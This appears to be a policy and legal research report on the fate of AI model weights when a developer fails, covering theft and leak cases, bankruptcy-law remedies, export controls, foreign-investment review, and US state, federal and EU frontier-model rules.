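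In August, the judge threw out Ding's seven convictions for economic espionage because prosecutors hadn't shown that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the seven convictions for stealing trade secrets, each of which carried up to ten years in prison, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding received a prison sentence one day short of a year, a $2,500 fine and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

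Developers have also sued departing staff. In August 2025, xAI accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of taking confidential files about its Grok chatbot before he was due to join OpenAI. The next month, Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, sued a former manager and his new employer, Mercor, alleging that he had taken more than 100 documents about Scale's customers and strategy. Accounts of the two suits don't mention weights.

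Outsiders have targeted AI companies' code and data. In May 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP offered to sell about 5 gigabytes of what it said was Mistral's internal code for roughly $25,000, and threatened to publish it for free if nobody bought it, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* noted that no public evidence at the time confirmed the files were genuine. Mistral acknowledged that attackers had tampered with software packages it publishes for developers, and said in *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* that its investigation found one affected developer's device and no impact on its infrastructure. At one byte per weight, 5 gigabytes would hold a model of about 5 billion weights, much smaller than the 70-billion-weight model that leaked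 in 2024.

In 2026, hackers stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) thought the data stolen in the wave of attacks that included this theft might be worth billions of dollars.

| Company and year | What got out | Were weights taken? | Was the company in financial trouble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Papers on chips and software | No | No |
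| Meta, 2023 | The LLaMA model | Yes | No; it was very profitable, but had recently cut 11,000 jobs |
| Mistral, 2024 | An old model | Yes | No; it had raised €385 million the month before |
| xAI, 2025 | Files about Grok (alleged) | None reported | No; it was losing money, but investors were giving it billions |
| Scale AI, 2025 | Over 100 documents (alleged) | None reported | Partly; it had lost customers and cut 14% of its staff |
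| Anthropic, 2026 | Internal documents; use of a model | No | No |
| Mistral, 2026 | Code (claimed by hackers) | None reported | No sign of it |
| Mercor, 2026 | Training data | None reported | No sign of it; investors had valued it at $10 billion in 2025 |

Mistral was growing quickly between its two incidents. Mensch told Fortune (2025) that its revenue had risen 25-fold in a year. Scale AI comes closest to being distressed. After Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025 and hired its chief executive, some large customers left because they didn't want to share their plans with a company so close to Meta. But Scale still had plenty of money from investors, and the lawsuit doesn't show that its layoffs led anyone to take documents.

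### Why distress might still raise the risk

Running out of money could make a leak more likely. Laid-off employees know the company's systems and may be angry with it. Chuck Randolph, a security executive quoted in ASIS International's *In the Wake of Mass Layoffs, Insider Threats Multiply*, says that departing employees may feel entitled to keep work they regard as their own, and that competitors may approach them for what they know. A company that stops paying its security suppliers may lose the monitoring it needs to detect a theft. During an auction, advisers and several bidders all want to examine the assets, which could give more people access to them.

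The effect of financial distress on leaks is hard to measure. In a 2024 conference paper, researchers at Binghamton University proposed an explanation of how mass layoffs could lead to data breaches, but little research has tested it.

Evidence from other industries suggests that departing employees put company data at risk. In a 2009 Ponemon Institute survey of 945 Americans who had lost or left a job in the previous year, 59% admitted to keeping company data, and 24% could still get into their former employer's systems. Symantec, which sells security products, paid for the survey. The survey also grouped people who had resigned with people who had lost their jobs, so it doesn't show that layoffs are riskier than resignations.

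Changes of ownership seem risky too. In *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals* (2023), the economist Nan Clement found that merging American hospitals had about a 6% chance of a data breach in the two years around the merger, compared with 3% at other times. Few hospital mergers involve bankruptcy, but the sale of an AI developer would cause similar disruption, with two sets of staff and systems and some confusion about who is responsible for what.

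The closest parallel to a failed AI developer may be NCIX, a Canadian computer retailer that went bankrupt in 2017. The following year, the security researcher Travis Doering found its old servers for sale through an online classified ad. They held unencrypted records about customers and employees. The seller said they came from a warehouse where NCIX had stopped paying rent. The landlord had the machines and NCIX no longer had staff to ask for them back, so nobody had to break in to get the data. Model weights on a forgotten server could end up with a stranger in much the same way.

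A breach can also contribute to financial distress. At 23andMe, the data breach came first, and the legal claims over it helped to bankrupt the company. A study that simply compared failed companies with healthy ones would therefore find more breaches among the failed ones, even if distress had no effect on security.

The record for AI weights is too short to show whether financial distress leads to leaks. Both confirmed leaks came from well-funded companies, but such companies own nearly all the models worth stealing. If, for example, 50 healthy developers each had a 2% chance of a leak in any year, they would have about three leaks in three years. Three distressed developers, each with a 10% chance, would average fewer than one leak over the same period and have a 39% chance of none (0.9^9 ≈ 0.39), despite each being five times as likely to leak. A distressed developer might also fail to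 notice a leak.

Financial distress probably makes leaks more likely, mainly because nobody is left to keep track of the copies. But the effect could be small, since a developer that has been failing for years usually has outdated models, which are less attractive to thieves, and may have fewer employees and partners with access. No public case shows distress causing a leak of weights. Leaks are also a problem at healthy developers, so preventing bankruptcies wouldn't solve it.

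### Developers that published their work as they closed

A few small AI companies have released software as they closed. Kite, which made an AI code-completion tool, shut down in November 2022 and put most of its code online. It had about 500,000 monthly users, but they wouldn't pay for the tool. Embodied, which made a talking robot for children called Moxie, ran short of money in late 2024. Moxie depended on the company's servers, so Embodied released software that let owners run a replacement server. That software still needed another company's language model, so Embodied had no major model of its own to release.

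Coqui, which trained models that imitate voices, had published the weights of its main model before it announced its closure in January 2024. People could keep downloading the model, but its licence covered only non-commercial use. Businesses had been able to buy a commercial licence from Coqui, but nobody could sell them one after the closure. A developer that wants its model to remain useful to businesses therefore needs to change the licence as well as leave the files online.

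None of these companies had a frontier model, and none of the releases is known to have led to a dispute with creditors. A developer with large debts and valuable weights would find it harder to release them.

### What the creditors could do

A developer that has filed for bankruptcy can't publish its weights without the judge's approval. Its managers also have a duty to preserve the estate's value for creditors, and publication would destroy most of what a buyer would pay for. If someone publishes the weights without permission, section 549 of the Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee challenge the transfer.

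Publishing before the filing is also risky. Section 548 lets a trustee undo certain transfers that a company made in the two years before it filed. One of the two main grounds is that the company intended to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. A founder who published the weights to keep them from a lender might well meet that description, even if the company was solvent at the time.

The second ground doesn't require bad intentions. The trustee has to show that the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" and was in poor financial health. It is enough that the company:

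- was insolvent, or became insolvent because of the transfer;
- had unreasonably little capital left for its business; or
- expected to take on debts that it couldn't pay when they fell due.

Suppose a developer called Larkfield owes $40 million. Its weights would sell for $12 million and its other assets are worth $18 million, so creditors could expect 75 cents on the dollar. Larkfield publishes the weights and files for bankruptcy six months later. Nobody will now pay much for the weights, so creditors get 45 cents. Larkfield was already insolvent when it published them and received little more than goodwill in return, so the trustee has a good case under section 548.

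If Larkfield had $60 million in assets, it would still be solvent after the release, with $48 million to cover its debts. But if it were losing $5 million a month, a trustee could argue that it had kept too little capital. Most states have similar laws that reach back about four years, and section 544 lets a trustee use them.

Larkfield could argue that it transferred nothing because it still had the weights. The trustee's best answer is probably that the company gave the public a licence and gave up the secrecy that made the weights valuable. That argument would be reasonable because the Code defines a transfer broadly, as almost any way of parting with property or an interest in it, but courts don't seem to have applied the definition to published weights. Larkfield couldn't rely on the section's protection for charitable gifts, which covers only gifts of money or financial instruments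 by individuals.

Winning a Section 548 claim over the release would do little for Larkfield's creditors, because thousands of people would already have copies of the weights. If the trustee sued the directors instead, their insurance might pay something. Section 548 can therefore discourage a release but can't reverse one, and a founder willing to risk a lawsuit can still publish the weights.

One lawful way to publish a failed company's work is to pay the people who would otherwise lose money. When the company behind the 3D graphics program Blender closed in 2002, its investors agreed to release the code for €100,000, and users raised the money in seven weeks. A charity could buy a model at a bankruptcy auction and publish it, and creditors would have no reason to object if it offered the best price. If nobody wants to buy the weights and the trustee abandons them, they usually return to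 the company, which could then publish them. In either case, the publisher would need the rights to any licensed base model and would have to consider whether the weights contained personal data.

### Whether publishing is better than selling

Publishing a failed developer's model lets people who rely on it keep using it. They could include a clinic that runs the model or someone attached to a companion chatbot. This matters most for models that no buyer would want. Mozilla points to a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. If a developer of such models failed, selling them might raise nothing for creditors, but deleting them could be a real loss to speakers.

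Open release could also help researchers. The senators who criticised Meta accepted that openness lets more people find a model's flaws and makes the industry less dependent on a few companies. But weights alone are of limited use for some research. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined included everything needed to recreate the training data. To support that research, a developer that is shutting down would also need to publish its records, which are more likely than weights to contain other people's secrets.

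The main argument against publishing weights is that nobody can take them back. Gopal and colleagues note that versions of Llama 2 without its safeguards appeared within two days of its release. *Beyond the Binary* reports that people can also weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model, and that ordinary tests often miss the change. Licence terms offer weak protection. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence forbade. A developer that has closed can't enforce its licence, warn users about a serious flaw or release a safer version.

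Publishing is worse than selling if the main worry is a careless owner, because it gives the weights to everyone, including careless people. Publishing an older model adds little danger if it is no more capable than models already available for free. But if an unreleased model has a rare and harmful skill, selling it to almost any buyer with decent security would probably be safer.

Meta shared LLaMA's weights only with approved researchers, but the weights still leaked. It might work better if one or two institutions kept a failed developer's weights and let researchers study the model on the institutions' machines, so that nobody else needed a copy.

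## Which legal duties follow the weights to a new owner

A bankruptcy judge mostly leaves safety to other laws. In the United States, those laws require very little of a careless buyer that is American and did not train the model. The government has several ways to stop a foreign buyer, but the state laws on frontier models bind the company that trained the model, and most of their duties stay with that company when someone else buys the files.

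### Export controls on weights

In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025) that the Bureau planned to refuse most applications but approve most of those for 18 partners, including Britain, Canada and Japan. Many companies based in the United States or those places could have used an exemption instead.

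According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the export control rule excluded open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Open models catch up quickly, so many failing developers' models would have fallen outside the rule by the time of a sale.

The rule also set strict security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad. This is the closest any US rule has come to a check on how well a new owner protects a model, but an American buyer could have kept the same files on a poorly protected server in the United States.

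Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The Bureau formally repealed most of it, including the classification for weights, on November 19, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

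The November rule tightened controls on computing instead. It can require a licence for advanced chips if an overseas data centre will use them to supply a large amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Training a frontier model takes many more chips than that and running one copy takes far fewer, so the rule is much better at stopping a Chinese company from training a new model than from running one it has bought.

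### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

The Commerce Department can also require a licence for a particular export by sending the company an is-informed letter. It sent one to Anthropic in June 2026, after reports that people could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

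| Date | What the Commerce Department did |
|---|---|
| June 12 | Required a licence before any foreign person could get Mythos or Fable, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States |
| June 26 | Exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Lifted the controls on both models |

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the June 12 letter. It couldn't separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it turned the models off for everyone.

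Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises several doubts about the letter's legal basis. The letter treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the Bureau had advised companies since 2009 that remote access to software generally isn't one. It also relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but required a licence for every foreign person. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. The government lifted the controls within about a week, so the court may never decide whether the letter was lawful.

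A letter that stopped a bankrupt developer from selling its weights to a Chinese company would probably be easier to defend, because sending files abroad is much more like an ordinary export than answering a question over the internet is, and China is one of the countries the regulation was written for. The department could also act faster than almost any other part of government, and a trustee who received such a letter on the morning of an auction would have to take it seriously.

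Under either kind of control, one American company can sell weights to another without an export licence, however bad the buyer's security is. An export means sending something out of the country or releasing it to a foreign person. The June letter also covered "in-country" transfers, but in these regulations those are changes of user or use within a foreign country. If the buyer had foreign engineers, a letter like the one to Anthropic could stop them from working on the model. But such a letter normally binds only its recipient, so the department would need to know about the sale and write to the new owner.

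The White House has also set up a voluntary pre-release review of advanced models, which is designed for developers and can take up to 30 days. The order that created it expressly rules out a mandatory licence, so a buyer could ignore the review, though the June letters suggest that the government might respond with export controls.

### Foreign buyers and the A123 sale

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can review a foreign purchase of an American business for risks to national security. It can negotiate conditions with the buyer, and the president can block the deal.

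The committee's best-known bankruptcy case involved A123 Systems, which made batteries for cars, power grids and the military. A123, which had received a large federal grant, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2012. Two months later, the American arm of Wanxiang, a Chinese maker of car parts, won the auction with a bid of about $257 million. Some members of Congress objected that a Chinese company would get technology that American taxpayers had helped fund.

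The seller had left A123's military and government contracts out of the Wanxiang deal. That part of the business went to Navitas Systems, an American company, for $2.25 million. The judge approved the sale in December, and the committee cleared Wanxiang's purchase in January 2013. Congress confirmed in a 2018 law that the committee's powers cover deals arising from a bankruptcy or a default on a debt.

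A bankrupt AI developer could copy part of this arrangement by keeping its most dangerous models out of a sale to a foreign buyer. Dividing a single model would be harder than separating A123's military contracts from its car batteries, because the same model may both write advertisements and find flaws in other companies' software.

The committee's powers have other limits when the asset is a file:

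- **The deal must involve a business.** A foreign company that bought the weights alone, without staff, customers or contracts, might argue that it had bought software instead of an American business.
- **Notice is often voluntary.** A buyer must notify the committee of some deals involving technology that needs an export licence. The November repeal removed the clearest reason for putting weights in that category, so it probably weakened this check too.
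- **Reversing a sale may not work.** The committee made the Chinese company Kunlun sell the dating app Grindr years after buying it. A similar order for weights could miss hidden copies.

The committee's full process can take 120 days: 45 for the review, 45 for an investigation, 15 for an extension and 15 for the president's decision. Character.AI planned to go from filing to closing in 80 days. A seller that is losing money every week will therefore tend to see a foreign bid as slower and less certain, which helps American bidders whether or not they are careful. Navitas, as an American buyer, didn't need the committee's approval.

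### A small company that buys a frontier model

Suppose Millbrook, an American company with $30 million in annual revenue, buys a model's weights from a bankrupt developer. The developer trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Millbrook fine-tunes it with another 10^22 operations and sells access to customers in California, New York and Germany.

| Law | Whom it binds | Size threshold for the main duties | Does it cover Millbrook? |
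|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Whoever trained, or began training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Large developers, and anyone who bought all the rights to their models | More than $100 million spent on computing for training, but a buyer took on the seller's status | Yes, if the seller kept no rights |
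| RAISE Act, as amended | The same companies as SB 53, with a New York connection | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | No |
| EU AI Act | Companies that develop a general-purpose model and offer it in the EU | No revenue threshold; stricter duties generally start at 10^25 operations | Probably, but the wording is unclear |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Whoever trained, or began training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | No |

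Under SB 53's definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a "frontier developer" is someone who trained or began training a frontier model, and who used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations to do it. Millbrook used 10^22 operations for fine-tuning, a ten-thousandth of that. Its model still counts as a frontier model because the law adds the fine-tuning to the original training. Millbrook would therefore own a frontier model without being a frontier developer, and only the bankrupt seller would fit that definition.

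SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold only adds duties for companies that are already frontier developers, so a bank with $50 billion in revenue could also buy the same weights and have no duties under the law.

Whether legal duties follow the weights can depend on the form of the deal. If Millbrook bought the developer's shares, the company that trained the model would still own it and would still be a frontier developer, with the same duties. In an asset sale, those duties would stay with the seller, which would be left almost empty. Selling a new subsidiary that held the weights, as 23andMe did with its data, would probably have the same effect as an asset sale, because the subsidiary wouldn't have trained the model.

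An estate selling a model that had never been released might first have to publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Both states define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying", which seems to include handing over its weights. A large developer would also have to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Outsiders would at least learn what was for sale, but no court is known to have considered this reading of the definition.

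A failing developer might not count as large. If its revenue fell to $400 million in the calendar year before the sale, it would no longer have to publish and follow a safety framework, including its plans for protecting unreleased weights, even though it still held the same models.

### The sentence New York removed

An early version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, provided that if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the buyer would become the "large developer". Under that version, Millbrook would have needed a written safety protocol, and it couldn't have deployed the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. These duties would have applied even if Millbrook used the model only internally, because the bill counted use as deployment.

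The clause was still in the bill the legislature sent to the governor, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the law into line with California's.

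That alignment removed the transfer clause. In its place, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it every two years or "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". The statement names the developer's main owners and contacts. This could alert officials to a sale between two large developers, but Millbrook isn't a large developer, so it wouldn't have to file.

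New York officials might try to use another part of the amended law, which penalises "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in the state without the required disclosure. But the law doesn't define a large frontier model, and it requires the disclosure only from large frontier developers. A court would probably conclude that Millbrook couldn't be penalised for failing to file a disclosure it wasn't required to make.

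The original clause applied only if the seller kept no rights, so it might not have covered the buyer if the developer kept a licence to use the weights it sold. A better version would cover anyone who takes control of a frontier model's weights, whatever rights the seller keeps. California has a regular opportunity to add such a clause because its Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and make recommendations, according to JD Supra. The same article cites a projection of about 30 models above the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. With that many models, some will probably belong to developers that fail.

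### Why European law might cover the buyer

The EU AI Act applies to providers, meaning companies that develop a general-purpose model, or have one developed for them, and put it on the European market under their own name. Millbrook neither developed the model nor had it developed, so it could argue that it isn't a provider. A regulator could reasonably reply that if a sale ended a provider's duties, any developer could avoid them by selling its model to a new company.

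European Commission guidelines published in 2025 cover a similar situation, in which a company modifies someone else's model. The company generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For Millbrook, that threshold would be 10^26 operations, 10,000 times as many as it used. Fine-tuning therefore wouldn't make Millbrook a provider, and a regulator would have to rely on the fact that it took over the model and sold access to it in Germany.

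If the Act did apply, Millbrook would have to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights adequately, even though it is small. A vetting process would cover much the same things. But Millbrook could probably avoid the Act by keeping the model out of Europe. A buyer that only ran the model inside an American office would lose no European business by doing this.

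### The same gap in the federal bill

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would create national rules for frontier developers, but it uses almost the same definition as the two states, so it wouldn't cover Millbrook.

The bill would better cover a developer that is failing but hasn't yet sold its models. It measures a developer's size by its spending as well as its revenue over three years. A developer that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion in that period would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor, even though it would be too small for California's main duties. The bill would also make developers report any unauthorised access to their weights, whereas the two state laws count such access as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

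The bill could make it harder for the government to restrict a dangerous model after a sale. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier developer's use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this would be the only power federal officials could use to restrict a model on those grounds. If Millbrook isn't a frontier developer, the Secretary might be unable to use the power against it, and other agencies might be barred from restricting the model because of that risk. A judge might well look for a way around that result, but Congress could prevent it by making the bill cover whoever holds the weights.

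The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as catastrophic-risk reporting and audits. States could still regulate companies that deploy or use AI, so a state could perhaps pass a law aimed at buyers like Millbrook.

Congress hasn't passed the bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's July 23 referral to two House committees as the latest action. Other AI bills have also moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

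Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, draws a similar line. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Millbrook meets neither condition. A developer that ran out of money and stopped training would also no longer be covered after a year, even if it still had its old models. The group limits its rules to a few rich developers because it thinks they pose the greatest risks. That is reasonable while only those developers hold their weights, but a bankruptcy sale can transfer the risk to a company that has never trained a model.

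### Toxic waste and patient records

Bankruptcy law already has rules for assets that could hurt people if neglected. Under section 959(b) of title 28 of the US Code, a trustee or debtor in possession must manage property according to the valid laws of the state where it is located, as its owner would have to. For example, a trustee running a bankrupt company's factory must still obey pollution limits.

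A bankrupt frontier developer would therefore have to keep following SB 53 while it held its weights. If it counted as a large developer, it would have to follow its own published security plans. But section 959(b) only requires compliance with state law and adds no safety rules of its own. Some courts apply it less readily to a trustee who is selling off a business than to one who is running it. Its duties fall on the estate, so they don't bind the buyer after the sale.

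The Supreme Court went further in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). Quanta Resources, a bankrupt waste-oil company, had more than 70,000 gallons of contaminated oil in leaking containers at a site in New York. Cleaning it up would have cost more than the property was worth, so the trustee abandoned the site. The abandonment ended the 24-hour guard and shut down the fire-suppression system. In a five-to-four decision, the Court held that a trustee can't abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards.

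The facts closely resemble those of a failed AI developer whose trustee stops paying for security and leaves a dangerous model on a rented server. Guarding the model should cost much less than cleaning up the New York site, which cost the state about $2.5 million. An estate can store weights cheaply, or delete them for almost nothing if nobody objects.

*Midlantic* would still be hard to apply. Anyone challenging the abandonment would have to identify a state law that it broke, and no state has a general law on how to store or dispose of model weights. The Court also warned that its exception was narrow and did not cover speculative future harm. A leaking drum is an obvious hazard, but showing that a model could help someone attack a hospital may require tests that the bankrupt developer never ran. The case also concerns abandonment, and a trustee who finds a buyer for the weights, even a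 careless one, doesn't need to abandon them.

Section 351 of the Bankruptcy Code deals with the patient records of a bankrupt health care business that can't afford to store them as the law requires. The trustee must follow these steps:

1. Publish a notice that the records will be destroyed if patients or insurers don't claim them within 365 days.
2. Try to contact each patient and the appropriate insurers directly during the first 180 days.
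3. If records remain unclaimed after the year, ask the appropriate federal agencies to take them. The agencies can refuse.
4. Destroy whatever is left so that nobody can recover it.

A chatbot company probably isn't a health care business, even if one of its characters poses as a therapist, so section 351 wouldn't protect its chats. The section also covers records, not models. Congress could create a similar procedure for weights that nobody buys, giving a government laboratory the chance to take them before the trustee deletes them. But section 351's waiting period is a year, which is far too long to leave a capable model with a company that can't pay for guards. The procedure also begins only when money for storage runs out, so it wouldn't stop a trustee from selling the weights to anyone who offered a good price.

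The Bankruptcy Code's rule on transferring patients better fits the problem of careless buyers. When a bankrupt hospital or nursing home is closing, section 704(a)(12) requires the trustee to make every reasonable effort to move patients to a nearby provider with similar services and "a reasonable quality of care", so the trustee has to consider how good the new provider is as well as the cost to the estate. Congress could require the same of a trustee who sells a frontier model, though the trustee would need some way to judge the bidders. State inspectors visit nursing homes and record what they find, but nobody does the same for American companies that hold model weights.
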